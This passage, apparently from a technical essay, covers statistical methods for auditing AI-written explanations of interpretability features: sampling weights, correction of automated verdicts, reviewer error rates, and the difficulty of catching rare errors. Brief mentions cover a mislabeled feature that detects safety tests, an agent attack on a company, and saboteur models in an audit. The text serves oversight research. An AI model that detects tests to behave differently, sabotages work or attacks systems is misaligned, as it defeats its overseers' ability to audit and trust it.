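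To do the same for explanations, auditors would give each one a weight and, on every draw, select it with probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. After 299 draws with no errors, they could claim that wrong explanations carry less than 1% of the total weight. The claim is only as useful as the weights, and there is no obvious measure, like dollar value, for setting them.

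Activation frequency is the easiest weight to use, because the pipeline has already recorded it. The bound then applies to someone who reads a text and looks up whichever features are active, since they will mostly encounter frequent ones. But suppose 50,000 features account for 99.5% of all activations. The explanations of the other 950,000 could all be wrong and add only 0.5 percentage points to the weighted error rate. A feature active on one token in 1,000 would be 10,000 times as likely to be drawn as one active on one token in 10 million, and a feature that was never active in the recorded text would never be drawn. Weighting by frequency is therefore a bad choice for a safety team looking for behaviour that appears only in rare situations.

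Another possible weight is a feature's causal effect, meaning how much the model's output changes when an experimenter switches the feature off or strengthens it. This is closer to what a safety team cares about, but measuring it takes far more computation, and the result depends on the prompts used. The effects of individual features also don't simply add up. If two features do the same job, switching off only one may change very little, so both would get low weights even though the pair matters.

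The weight should match the kind of claim that reviewers test. Liu and colleagues compared what activates a feature with what it makes the model produce. Among features with reliable explanations of both, the two meanings differed in 70.7% of cases. They give the example of a feature that activates on words about cats but makes the model more likely to write "cute" or "lovely". If auditors weighted this feature by its effect on the output but tested only whether "words about cats" described its inputs, they would approve an explanation that omits that effect.

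Weighting reviews by safety relevance can miss serious errors if people or models judge relevance from the explanations. A feature that detects safety tests might be wrongly explained as "school exams", so it would look harmless and get a low weight. Audits that select invoices by recorded value have a similar weakness, since an invoice entered as $100 instead of $100,000 has little chance of selection. Barez and colleagues suggest that people could concentrate on features with safety-relevant descriptions, which makes sense for finding suspicious features but would miss the mislabeled test detector. In the workflow they propose, software ranks features by "importance metrics" and people review the rankings. Those metrics would be safer if they came from evidence other than the explanations, such as how much more active a feature is on test prompts that involve deception.

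No single weight seems good enough to use alone. Auditors could draw 368 explanations with chances proportional to an importance weight and another 368 with equal chances. If they found no errors in either sample, they could claim with 95% confidence that wrong explanations make up both less than 1% of the total weight and less than 1% of the total number. The equal-chance sample would protect them if the weight were badly chosen, but it couldn't rule out errors in fewer than 1% of explanations.

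### Correcting automated verdicts with human ones

Automated scores can also improve an estimate without affecting which explanations people review. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes how to combine many predictions with a few trusted measurements. Here, a language model labels all million explanations pass or fail, and people label a random sample of them. An estimate based only on the model's labels would include any bias in them, so the method uses the sample to measure that bias and subtract it.

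Let J be the share of the million that the model marks wrong, j the share of the sample that it marks wrong, and q the share of the sample that people mark wrong. The estimated error rate is

J − (j − q).

Say the model marks 6% of the million wrong. In a random sample of 500, it marks 32 wrong (6.4%) and people mark 22 wrong (4.4%). The model overstates the error rate in the sample by two percentage points, so the estimate for the million is 6% − 2% = 4%. This is lower than the 4.4% from the human verdicts alone because the model marked a larger share wrong in the sample than in the million, which suggests that the sample had a slightly higher share of errors.

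The uncertainty now depends mainly on how much the model and the people disagree. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(D/n + V/N),

where D is the variance of the difference between the two verdicts, V is the variance of the model's verdicts, n is the number of human reviews and N is the number of automated ones. With a million automated verdicts, the second term is close to zero. If the model and the people agreed on 19 of the errors, D would be 0.032, compared with 0.042 for the human verdicts alone. The margin would shrink from 1.8 to 1.6 percentage points.

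*PPI++* (2023) improves on this by multiplying the model's verdicts by a number λ, so the estimate becomes q − λ(j − J). Setting λ to 0 ignores the model, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. If ρ is the correlation between human and automated verdicts, the best λ is ρ times the standard deviation of the human verdicts divided by that of the automated ones. The variance is then 1 − ρ² times what it would be without the model. In the example, ρ is 0.7 and the best λ is 0.59. Since 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, the auditors need about 255 reviews instead of 500 for the same precision. The original method would need about three-quarters of the 500 here, and 60% if both kinds of verdict were equally variable.

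The gain drops quickly at lower correlations. At 0.5 the auditors need 75% of the reviews, and at 0.3 they need 91%. In the earlier example with 10,000 flagged explanations, the correlation between being flagged and being wrong is only 0.36, so the method saves 13%, the same as proportional allocation. Neyman allocation saves 58% with the same flags because it also uses them to decide which explanations people review.

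A correlation of 0.7 is plausible for current scores but not a safe assumption. Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between fuzzing scores and human ratings. Liu and colleagues report 0.81 and 0.78 between their automated score and the ratings of two researchers, on 40 features chosen to include low, middle and high scores. Such a sample probably gives a higher correlation than a random one would, because very good and very bad explanations are easy to tell apart. An audit needs the correlation between pass/fail verdicts in the population that the auditors sample. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for planning the number of human reviews, which reduce to the ordinary ones if the predictions are uninformative. It warns that treating predictions as trusted measurements leads researchers to plan samples that are too small.

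The saving also has to cover the cost of the automated verdicts. Cutting the number of reviews from 500 to 255 saves about 51 hours, or roughly $1,000 at $20 an hour, while scoring a million explanations by detection costs about $5,900. If the scores don't already exist, the auditors can score a random sample of 25,000 explanations for about $150 and lose very little precision, because N only has to be much larger than n.

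The method remains valid when the predictions are poor, but reusing the reviewed sample to tune them can make it invalid. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the predictions must be independent of the data used to correct them, since otherwise the prediction errors look too small and the intervals are too narrow. Auditors who adjust the model's prompt until it agrees with their 500 human verdicts therefore need a new sample for the correction.

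The usual interval is also unreliable when there are few disagreements, much like the normal formula for clean samples. Suppose the model marks 0.3% of the million wrong and agrees with people on all 500 sampled explanations. D is then zero, and the formula gives an interval of about 0.3% plus or minus 0.01 percentage points. But the model could still have missed errors in up to 0.6% of the million, even though reviewers found none in the 500, so a safe upper bound on the error rate is 0.9%. An auditor who wants a guarantee for a nearly clean collection should use one of the versions from Angelopoulos and colleagues that don't rely on large-sample approximations.

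Automated verdicts help least with errors that the model cannot detect. Suppose 4% of the explanations are wrong, and the model catches three-quarters of these errors without any false alarms. It cannot detect the rest, which are 1% of the explanations, perhaps because they involve contexts missing from the text used for scoring. The correlation between verdicts and actual errors is 0.86, and the auditors need only 26% as many reviews to estimate the total number of errors as they would without the verdicts. But the laboratory will presumably use the same verdicts to find and rewrite the 30,000 explanations marked wrong. If the rewrites fix those errors, the 10,000 undetected errors remain, the model marks nothing wrong, and its verdicts no longer reduce the number of reviews needed.

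People can find those 10,000 errors in a random sample only if they look at evidence that the model didn't have. If they judge each explanation from the same snippets the model used, they will tend to miss the same errors, and their agreement with the model will make the correlation look better than it is.

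## Measuring and correcting for mistakes by the reviewers

Every bound so far assumes that reviewers reject all the wrong explanations and none of the correct ones. In practice, they will accept some wrong explanations, which makes the collection look better than it is, and reject some correct ones, which makes it look worse. Auditors can correct for both kinds of mistake if they know how often each occurs. Estimating those rates is harder than making the correction, because nobody has a list of the right answers.

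### From verdicts to the true error rate

A reviewer's sensitivity, s, is the probability that they mark a wrong explanation as wrong. Their false alarm rate, f, is the probability that they mark a correct explanation as wrong. If a share p of the explanations is wrong, reviewers will on average mark a share

r = s × p + f × (1 − p).

Auditors observe r and want p, so they solve for it:

p = (r − f) / (s − f).

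The Rogan-Gladen estimator can correct for reviewers' mistakes. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for working out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of wrong explanations and mark 2% of correct ones wrong. If they mark 22 of 500 explanations wrong (4.4%), the estimated share that are actually wrong is (0.044 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02) = 0.024 / 0.58, or 4.1%. This is close to the raw share only because the mistakes nearly cancel. About 10 of the 22 marks are false alarms, and the reviewers missed about 8 wrong explanations. Dividing by 0.58 also widens the margin of error from 1.8 percentage points to 3.1, and narrowing it back to 1.8 would take about three times as many reviews.

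A clean sample is easier to correct. False alarms only make a clean sample less likely, so auditors can safely ignore them. Each review then turns up an error with probability s × p, and at 60% sensitivity a 1% bound needs

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.6 × 0.01) = 497.8,

or 498 clean reviews instead of 299. At 30% sensitivity it needs 998. Auditors who already have a clean sample can divide the usual bound by the sensitivity, so 299 clean reviews by people who catch 60% of errors support a bound of about 1.7%.

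### When false alarms outnumber errors

False alarms distort the results most when errors are rare. Suppose people review 3,000 explanations from a collection with a true error rate of 0.1%. The sample will contain about three wrong explanations, and at 60% sensitivity the reviewers will find about two of them. If they also mark 2% of the correct explanations as wrong, they will raise about 60 false alarms. Counting all 62 as errors would give an estimated error rate of 2.1%, about twenty times too high. Under the (773, 3) plan, the same reviewers would raise about 15 false alarms in a sample from an error-free batch, so the batch would almost certainly fail.

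The Rogan-Gladen formula gives an estimated error rate of 0.11% from the 62 marks, but only if the false alarm rate is exactly 2%. At 1.5%, the estimate is 0.97%, and at 2.5% it is negative. Measuring the false alarm rate precisely enough would take a lot of work. If reviewers marked 20 of 1,000 explanations known to be correct as wrong, the 95% interval for their false alarm rate would still run from 1.2% to 3.1%. Even if the rate were known to be exactly 2%, the upper bound on the error rate from 62 marks would be about 0.9%, compared with 0.1% from 3,000 reviews that found no errors, done by people who never make mistakes.

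Rechecking the marked explanations is usually better. A panel could spend an hour on each of the 62, which would add 62 hours to a review that has already taken about 625. If the panel removes all the false alarms and confirms the two real errors, the upper bound falls to about 0.35%. The auditors should mix in some unmarked explanations so that the panel can't tell what the first reviewers decided. But a panel that sees mostly marked explanations will find few of the errors that the first reviewers missed, so the auditors still need to know the reviewers' sensitivity.

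### Every verdict rests on a sample of inputs

A careful reviewer can miss an error because it doesn't appear in the passages they read. A feature may be active in thousands of passages, and the reviewer reads perhaps 20. If the explanation fails on 5% of the passages that activate the feature, the probability that 20 random ones all fit the explanation is 0.95^20, or 36%. A reviewer who judges every passage correctly therefore has a sensitivity of at most 64% for errors of this size. Raising the sensitivity to 95% takes 59 passages per explanation, for the same reason that a 5% error bound takes 59 clean reviews.

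If the auditors define a correct explanation using passages fixed in advance, as suggested earlier, the reviewer has missed nothing. But if they want to claim that explanations hold in at least 95% of activating contexts, they have to include the 36% in their estimate of sensitivity.

Reviewers also misjudge individual passages. In one experiment, online crowd workers misjudged 23% of the items they rated. At that error rate, a reviewer checking 20 passages would wrongly mark at least one as a failure for 99.5% of perfect explanations, so a test that allows no failures would reject nearly every explanation. Requiring only 16 of the 20 passages to match would still reject a perfect explanation about half the time.

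### Choosing inputs and pooling raters

The 23% comes from *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which addresses both the choice of inputs and noise in the ratings. The study evaluated explanations of neurons in two image models, using raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Earlier crowd studies typically showed raters only the images that activated a neuron most. Oikarinen and colleagues wanted to cover the full range of activations, so they scored each explanation by the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the concept that the explanation names. To measure this exactly, people would have to label all 50,000 images in a set, which would cost about $600 per explanation.

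Most concepts are too rare for a random subset of the images to be useful. If 50 of the 50,000 images show the concept, a random 180 will usually contain none of them. The study therefore used importance sampling, which means drawing informative images more often and then correcting for their higher chance of selection. An image is informative if it contributes a lot to the correlation, as a strongly activating image that shows the concept does. Finding these images requires labels that aren't known beforehand, so the study estimated them with SigLIP, an image-text model that takes little compute to run.

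The sampling gives SigLIP's choices 80% of the weight and spreads the other 20% evenly over all images. Each rating counts in proportion to p/q, where p is the image's chance of selection under equal sampling and q is its actual chance. The even 20% keeps q at or above a fifth of p, so no rating can count more than five times as much as it would under equal sampling. Oikarinen and colleagues report that this method reduces the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

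They combine several ratings of an image by starting from a prior probability that the concept is present and updating it with each rating. If raters are wrong 23% of the time, each "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3, and each "no" divides them by the same number. From a prior of 5%, three yeses raise the probability to 66%, but two yeses and a no raise it only to 15%. A majority vote would count the concept as present in both cases. SigLIP can also supply the prior. If its estimate is 50%, the same sets of ratings give 97% and 77%. Pooling ratings this way reduces the number needed per image by a factor of about three, and the two methods together reduce the cost by a factor of about 40.

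The main study compared five explanation methods on 100 random neurons from each model, for a total of 1,000 explanations. Three raters judged 180 images for each explanation. In each task, a rater looked at 15 images and selected those containing the concept. The rater earned five cents per task and Amazon took one, so the study cost $2.16 per explanation and $2,160 in total, instead of about $90,000. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that a task took about 15 seconds, so each explanation took about nine minutes of rater time, not much less than the 12.5 minutes in the study by Chiaburu and colleagues.

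The best method reached an average correlation of only about 0.2. Newer methods built on large language models did no better than simpler ones. The researchers attribute this partly to the newer methods' focus on the strongest activations.

They also tested the procedure on ten neurons for which the image set already had labels. With 180 images and three raters, the estimated correlations were off by about 20% on average with SigLIP's prior and 25% without it. These estimates are accurate enough to compare methods over 100 neurons, but not to pass or fail a single explanation near a threshold, since a true correlation of 0.5 could easily be estimated as 0.4 or 0.6. A laboratory auditing language-model features would also pay more, because reading a passage takes longer than the one second that raters spent on an image.

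The savings depend on how well the guiding model recognises the concept. The table gives the average error in the correlation from 180 images without rating noise, grouped by SigLIP's accuracy. Accuracy is the chance that SigLIP ranks an image with the concept above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| SigLIP's accuracy on the concept | Neurons | Error, images drawn equally | Error, images drawn with SigLIP |
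|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.6 | 217 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 209 | 41% | 35% |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 204 | 45% | 30% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 359 | 51% | 21% |
| above 0.99 | 1,059 | 68% | 9% |

Guided sampling reduces the error more than sevenfold when SigLIP recognises the concept almost perfectly, but the gain disappears when SigLIP does little better than guessing. An auditor should therefore expect little help with features that represent concepts that models recognise poorly. Drawing images by the neuron's activation, without a guiding model, helped less but still clearly beat equal sampling.

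Using SigLIP as the prior carries a different risk, because the winning method, Linear Explanations, also uses SigLIP's guesses to write its explanations. If SigLIP misjudges a concept, the same error could lead to a bad explanation and then a favourable prior for it. Linear Explanations' lead over the runner-up, CLIP-Dissect, was not statistically significant in either model with a flat prior, but became significant in both with SigLIP's prior. Its average score in one model also rose from 0.10 to 0.25. The ranking may still be right, since Linear Explanations came first however the researchers combined the ratings.

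### How well reviewers agree

Raw agreement between reviewers, which researchers often report as evidence that their verdicts are reliable, means little when errors are rare. If two reviewers each fail 2 explanations out of 100 and never the same ones, they agree on 96 of the 100 but not on any of the failures. A statistic called kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and slightly below 0 in this example.

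Kappa among the crowd raters was 0.40 in the test with known labels but only 0.27 and 0.19 in the main study. Oikarinen and colleagues blame both poor answers and poor explanations, such as "Undetermined Selectivity", which no rater could apply to an image. Kappa was 0.77 when three of the researchers themselves rated 150 images for each of the ten test neurons. Better reviewers therefore help, but they cost far more than five cents a task.

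In Liu and colleagues' study, the two researchers agreed with the automated system's pass/fail verdicts on 38 and 37 of the 40 features. A second language model, given the same evidence and scoring rules as the first, agreed with it on only 80% of such verdicts across a larger set. The human figures are encouraging, but they don't give the system's sensitivity. If a researcher failed 4 of the 40 explanations and the system passed 2 of those 4 but agreed on the rest, they would agree on 95% of features even though the system had missed half the failures.

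The three experts who tested DECODE, the diagnostic tool mentioned earlier, agreed with one another at kappas of 0.48 to 0.66. They differed mainly in how much disorder they allowed before calling a feature patternless. Kim and colleagues compared each expert's session with reference labels for 233 features. The sessions identified 67% to 87% of the patternless features, while a rule using only automated scores and the tool's default thresholds found 10%. But the sessions also assigned 25% to 45% of the well-explained features to some kind of failure. These ranges are roughly the reviewers' sensitivity and false alarm rate, and if few explanations are wrong, false alarms at this rate would outnumber the real errors. The figures probably understate the experts' accuracy, because they include the classifier's labels as well as the experts' own, and many of the 233 features were ambiguous.

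### Reading the machine's answer first

Reviewers who see the machine's explanation before the evidence may search for what it describes and overlook everything else, which psychologists call anchoring. One of the three DECODE experts read a summary of the machine explanations before looking at the passages. For one feature the summary was "missing". The expert found few matches for that idea and rejected the explanations, but later looked more closely, found phrases such as "citation omitted" that expressed the same idea in other words, and reversed the verdict. The same happened with two more features. The other two experts formed their own view from the passages first, and Kim and colleagues saw no such reversals from them.

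Three reversals by one person are weak evidence, and all three were false alarms. Missed errors would worry an auditor more and would be harder to notice, because a reviewer who has found what the explanation describes has no reason to look again. The reference labels may have a similar problem. One of the researchers and Claude Opus 4.8 labelled the features separately, but the researcher consulted the model's reasons before choosing the final labels.

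Kim and colleagues recommend that tools show the evidence before the explanation. In an audit, reviewers could write down what they think activates the feature before they see the software's explanation. This takes longer, and a reviewer who found no pattern may still adopt the software's explanation. Barez and colleagues propose hiding how each item entered the sample. The two measures complement each other, since a reviewer who doesn't know how an item was chosen can still be anchored by the explanation.

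### Planting wrong explanations

Auditors can measure sensitivity most directly by mixing explanations known to be wrong into the sample, without telling the reviewers which ones or how many. They count how many of these the reviewers catch, then leave them out when calculating the bound for the real explanations. Because the measured sensitivity is itself uncertain, they should use the lowest value compatible with the result. In the table, the auditors allow a 2.5% risk that the sensitivity is lower than stated and a 2.5% risk that the sample came out clean by chance, for the usual total of 5%.

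| Planted errors | Caught | Sensitivity is at least | Clean reviews for a 1% bound | Total reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 36% | 1,022 | 1,042 |
| 100 | 60 | 50% | 741 | 841 |
| 400 | 240 | 55% | about 670 | about 1,070 |

About 100 plants seems sensible here. With 20, the sensitivity is so uncertain that the auditors have to review many more real explanations, and with 400 they spend too much time on the plants.

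The bigger problem is making planted errors that resemble real ones. The easiest method is to swap the explanations of two unrelated features, but nearly anyone would notice that "days of the week" doesn't fit a feature for chess openings. An explanation that leaves out one condition, or covers only the strongest activations, is much harder to catch. Suppose reviewers catch 48 of 50 swapped explanations and 15 of 50 subtle errors. Their overall sensitivity is 63%, but if most real errors are subtle, their sensitivity to real errors is about 30%, and a 1% bound requires roughly twice as many clean reviews as the 63% figure would imply.

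The crowd studies show how much the measured error rate depends on the test items. An earlier version, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), measured a rater error rate of 13% on five neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard". The 2026 version measured 23% on ten neurons. The fall in kappa between the test and the main study suggests that raters found real explanations harder than the test items.

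Laboratories could instead plant real errors that an expert panel confirmed in an earlier audit. These are more realistic, but they include only errors that somebody found. Plants may also make reviewers more alert. With 100 plants among 841 explanations, about one in eight is wrong, and people who find errors that often will probably search harder than people who have just passed 300 explanations in a row.

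### Reviewing everything twice

If two reviewers work independently and each catches 60% of errors, together they catch 84%. But if the auditors count an explanation as wrong whenever either reviewer marks it, the false alarm rate nearly doubles, from 2% to 4%. If they count only explanations that both reviewers mark, the false alarm rate falls to 0.04%, but the sensitivity drops to 36%. Auditors can avoid this choice by sending every marked explanation to a panel.

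For a clean sample, double review is an inefficient way to tighten the bound. At 84% sensitivity, a 1% bound takes 356 explanations, or 712 separate reviews, whereas single review at 60% takes only 498. The main benefit of double review is that auditors can estimate sensitivity without planting errors. Say one reviewer finds 12 real errors and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The first caught 6 of the second's 10 and the second caught 6 of the first's 12, so their sensitivities are about 60% and 50%. The sample contains about 12 × 10 / 6 = 20 errors. Together the reviewers found 16, so they both missed about 4. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking animals and counting how many they catch again. Auditors could limit double review to part of the sample.

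The estimate assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent, and they rarely will be. If a sample contains 10 obvious errors that both reviewers catch and 10 obscure ones that both miss, they will report the same 10, and the calculation will give a sensitivity of 100% even though they missed half the errors.

Data from the crowd study suggest that hard items of this kind are common. Oikarinen and colleagues fitted a model to the test ratings in which each image-concept pair has its own error rate. The fitted error rates average 23%, but the fitted parameters imply that about one pair in eight misleads more than half of the raters, though some of these pairs may have faulty reference labels. When a pair misleads most raters, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Adding reviewers therefore works well against careless mistakes but poorly against mistakes caused by misleading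 or missing evidence.

### Errors that the explainer and the reviewers share

Suppose the 10,000 errors that the automated verdicts missed in the earlier example all occur in contexts that the recorded text doesn't include. Reviewers who read passages from the same text would have zero sensitivity to these errors.

Let h be the share of explanations with a hidden error and v the share with a visible one. Without false alarms, the share that reviewers mark is

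r = s × v + 0 × h = s × v.

The reviewers' findings don't depend on h, the rate of errors they can't detect. If v, the rate of errors they can detect, is zero and h is 1%, they will find nothing wrong in a sample of 299, or even in all million explanations. A larger sample reduces sampling error, but the estimated error rate will still be 1 percentage point too low. Dividing the observed error rate by the reviewers' sensitivity to planted errors doesn't correct this unless the planted errors include the kind they miss. Adding a second reviewer doesn't help if neither can detect these errors.

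Reviewers who see only the strongest activations will share errors with an explainer that saw the same ones. One neuron in the crowd study was active on both trains and invertebrates. If its strongest images all showed trains, an explainer would write "trains" and every reviewer would agree. People may also have to rely on AI to check AI-written work. According to METR's report on an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the outside investigators had so many long transcripts that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

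The remedy is to give reviewers evidence that the explainer didn't have. At a minimum, they should see passages from a different text collection, including some that activate the feature only weakly. They could also write their own test sentences and see whether the feature responds, as one of the DECODE experts asked to do. Liu and colleagues describe an easy way to get new evidence. Software inserts every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template and records which ones activate the feature. This can find words that the recorded text lacks, but not patterns that depend on a longer context. Their system also has a language model write near-miss prompts, which fall just outside the explanation and should not activate the feature. If the same model wrote the explanation, it may miss the same exceptions again, so a person or a different model should write the prompts.

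A causal test gives another kind of evidence. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) labelled the filters of a small ten-class image classifier, the components that respond to visual patterns, by the classes on which each was most active. They then switched off the eight filters most closely linked to a class. On images the classifier had got right, its accuracy fell by 38 percentage points on average, compared with less than 4 for random filters. A fault in the activation statistics would probably have weakened this effect. For deer, however, the difference was only about 5 points, perhaps because more of the work for that class happens elsewhere. A reviewer therefore shouldn't treat a weak effect as proof of a wrong label.

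Each new source of evidence raises the reviewers' sensitivity only to errors that it can reveal. Reviewers who are also shown passages in French may catch explanations that fail in French, but they will still pass those that fail only in computer code. Auditors should therefore publish the bound together with a description of what the reviewers saw, including the text collections, the number of passages and the range of activations. If the explainer and the reviewers worked from the same passages, readers should take the bound to cover only errors visible in those passages.

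## Why rare wrong explanations escape the sample

Even reviewers who never make a mistake can find only the errors in their sample. This hardly matters if 4% of the million explanations are wrong, because a few hundred draws will include several. But a safety team may be worried about much rarer errors, such as ten explanations that give a harmless-sounding description of a dangerous feature. Ten in a million is an error rate of 0.001%, and any random sample small enough for people to read will probably contain none of them.

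### The chance of missing every error

Suppose k of N explanations are wrong and reviewers draw n at random. The first wrong explanation stays out of the sample with probability (N − n)/N. If it does, N − n − 1 of the other N − 1 explanations are also outside the sample, so the second escapes with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1). Continuing in this way gives k factors to multiply. As long as k is small, each factor is close to 1 − n/N, so the chance that the sample misses all k errors is about

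(1 − n/N)^k.

If reviewers check 3,000 of a million explanations, n/N is 0.003. If ten of the million are wrong, the sample misses all ten with probability 0.997^10, or about 97%. The table gives the chance of missing every error in other cases, along with the reviewing time at the earlier pace of 12.5 minutes per explanation.

| Reviews out of 1,000,000 | Hours | 1 wrong | 10 wrong | 100 wrong | 1,000 wrong |
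|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 104 | 99.95% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 625 | 99.7% | 97% | 74% | 5% |
| 50,000 | 10,417 | 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0 |

Population size barely affects a bound on the error rate, but it greatly affects the chance of finding any of a fixed number of errors. If a collection of 10,000 explanations contains ten errors, 3,000 reviews would find at least one about 97% of the time. That chance falls to 3% in a collection of a million, because the ten errors are spread among 100 times as many explanations.

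The formula also gives the earlier limit of 58 errors after a clean 5% sample. If 58 explanations were wrong, 50,000 reviews would miss them all 5.1% of the time. With 59, the chance falls to 4.8%, so the sample rules out 59 or more errors at 95% confidence. It doesn't rule out ten, since a collection with ten errors would produce a clean sample 60% of the time.

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error they read. If they catch only a share s, each error escapes with probability 1 − s × n/N. When s is 60%, a clean 5% sample rules out 99 or more errors, instead of 59 or more. Reviewers who read all one million explanations once would still have a 40% chance of missing any particular error.

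### Finding one error and finding all of them

If k of N explanations are wrong and auditors check n of the N at random, the chance that they miss every error is about (1 − n/N)^k. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, they need n large enough to bring this down to 0.05. The chance that they find all k errors is about (n/N)^k, which must reach 0.95 for them to have a 95% chance of finding every error.

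| Wrong explanations in the million | Reviews for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Hours | Reviews for a 95% chance of finding all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950,000 | about 198,000 | 950,000 |
| 10 | about 259,000 | about 54,000 | about 995,000 |
| 100 | about 29,500 | about 6,100 | about 999,500 |

As the number of errors grows, the sample becomes more likely to contain at least one but less likely to contain them all. With ten errors and 259,000 reviews, the sample contains 2.6 errors on average, and the chance that it contains all ten is about 1 in 740,000.

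Finding one error is sometimes enough, because it refutes a claim that the catalogue has no errors of that kind and may reveal a cause that leads to others. For example, if an explanation is wrong because the recorded text contained no Arabic, the auditors can go straight to other features that are active on Arabic. But a team that wants to correct the catalogue, or rely on it to rule something out, needs to find all the errors. A 5% sample finds 5% of them on average. If reviewers find one error in a sample of 50,000 explanations from a catalogue of one million, the natural estimate is 20 errors in the whole catalogue, and up to 92 would be compatible with the result at 95% confidence.

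### The same limit in software testing

Engineers reached this limit decades ago with software that controls aircraft and nuclear plants. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the most quoted requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

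In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to show by testing that a program fails very rarely. They start from the probability of at least one failure in n inputs, 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is one minus the clean-sample formula. If a program has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the first failure would take about 10 billion hours on average, or 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years, and a tester would need to see more than one failure to estimate the rate with any precision.

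The obstacle is the number of trials, so it is smaller when each trial is quick. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a month could be tested to the same standard in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. But they point out that someone also has to check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program. Explanations have to be checked too. Software could check all million explanations quickly, but the result would then depend on how well the software recognises errors. A catalogue of explanations is finite, unlike the stream of inputs to an aircraft, so a complete review is possible in principle.

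Butler and Finelli also examined a shortcut in which testers fix each bug they find and project the improvement forward. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Testers find the common faults first, so the remaining ones are increasingly hard to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A laboratory that improves its explainer after every audit can expect a similar pattern, because the remaining errors will be the ones that samples rarely contain.

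The calculation of testing time is hard to dispute. It shows that direct testing can't establish very low failure rates in a reasonable time, but it doesn't show that the software is unreliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell system's telephone switches as an example of extremely reliable products. Until a large outage in January 1990, the switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime per year. People knew how reliable they were only because many copies had been in use for a long time.

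### What earlier evidence can add

If a sample can't support the claim, perhaps other evidence can. Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics to see how much. For an observer who starts with almost no idea of the failure rate, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a probability of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of running for another t hours. It therefore has only an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has.

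The equivalent starting point for a catalogue of N = 1,000,000 explanations is that every number of errors from zero to a million is equally likely. After n clean reviews, the probability that the whole catalogue is error-free is (n + 1)/(N + 1), which is 0.3% for 3,000 reviews and 5% for 50,000. Few people would start from such a belief, and Littlewood and Strigini call their own version rather unrealistic. They therefore also ask what someone would have to believe beforehand to reach a strong conclusion from a short test.

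In one example, a program has run for 1,000 hours and is required to have a 50% chance of lasting a million. One set of prior beliefs that would justify concluding that it meets this requirement already gives it a 46% chance before the test begins, so the test adds only four percentage points.

Clean reviews have just as little effect on beliefs about rare errors. Suppose a safety team thinks it equally likely that the catalogue has no dangerous errors and that it has ten. By Bayes' rule, 3,000 clean reviews raise the probability of none from 50% to

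0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.97) = 51%,

and 50,000 clean reviews raise it to 63%.

A good track record would allow a more optimistic starting estimate. If a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and the observer began with no opinion about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten earlier catalogues with no dangerous errors would give 11/12, or 91.7%. If the alternative is a catalogue with ten such errors, 3,000 clean reviews raise this to 91.9%. But a laboratory can't confirm that any earlier catalogue was free of dangerous errors. The explainer and the model under study will also have changed, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software projects are.

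They conclude that combining different kinds of evidence can support slightly stronger claims, but not ones as strong as the requirements demanded. Industry standards largely reflect this limit. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing for the most critical software while recognising that very high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way. Littlewood and Strigini describe a more direct UK nuclear guideline. Engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so any system that had to be safer needed a separate protection system. A similar rule seems sensible for explanations. If a decision would be safe only if all million explanations were correct, the laboratory needs another safeguard.

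### Screening for rare errors

Auditors can improve their chances of finding rare errors by reviewing explanations flagged by a screen, such as an automated score, instead of a random sample. Suppose ten of a million explanations are wrong, and the screen flags 10,000 explanations, including nine of the wrong ones. Reviewers who read all 10,000 and recognise every error will find nine. A random sample of the same size would contain 0.1 errors on average, and it would take a random sample of about 900,000 to contain nine.

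In a test audit at Anthropic, an automated agent working alone exposed only one of three saboteur models. A person helped catch the other two by reading some of the transcripts that scored highest for concerning behaviour. Three cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that ranking transcripts can be useful even when the agent's own conclusions miss most of the problems.

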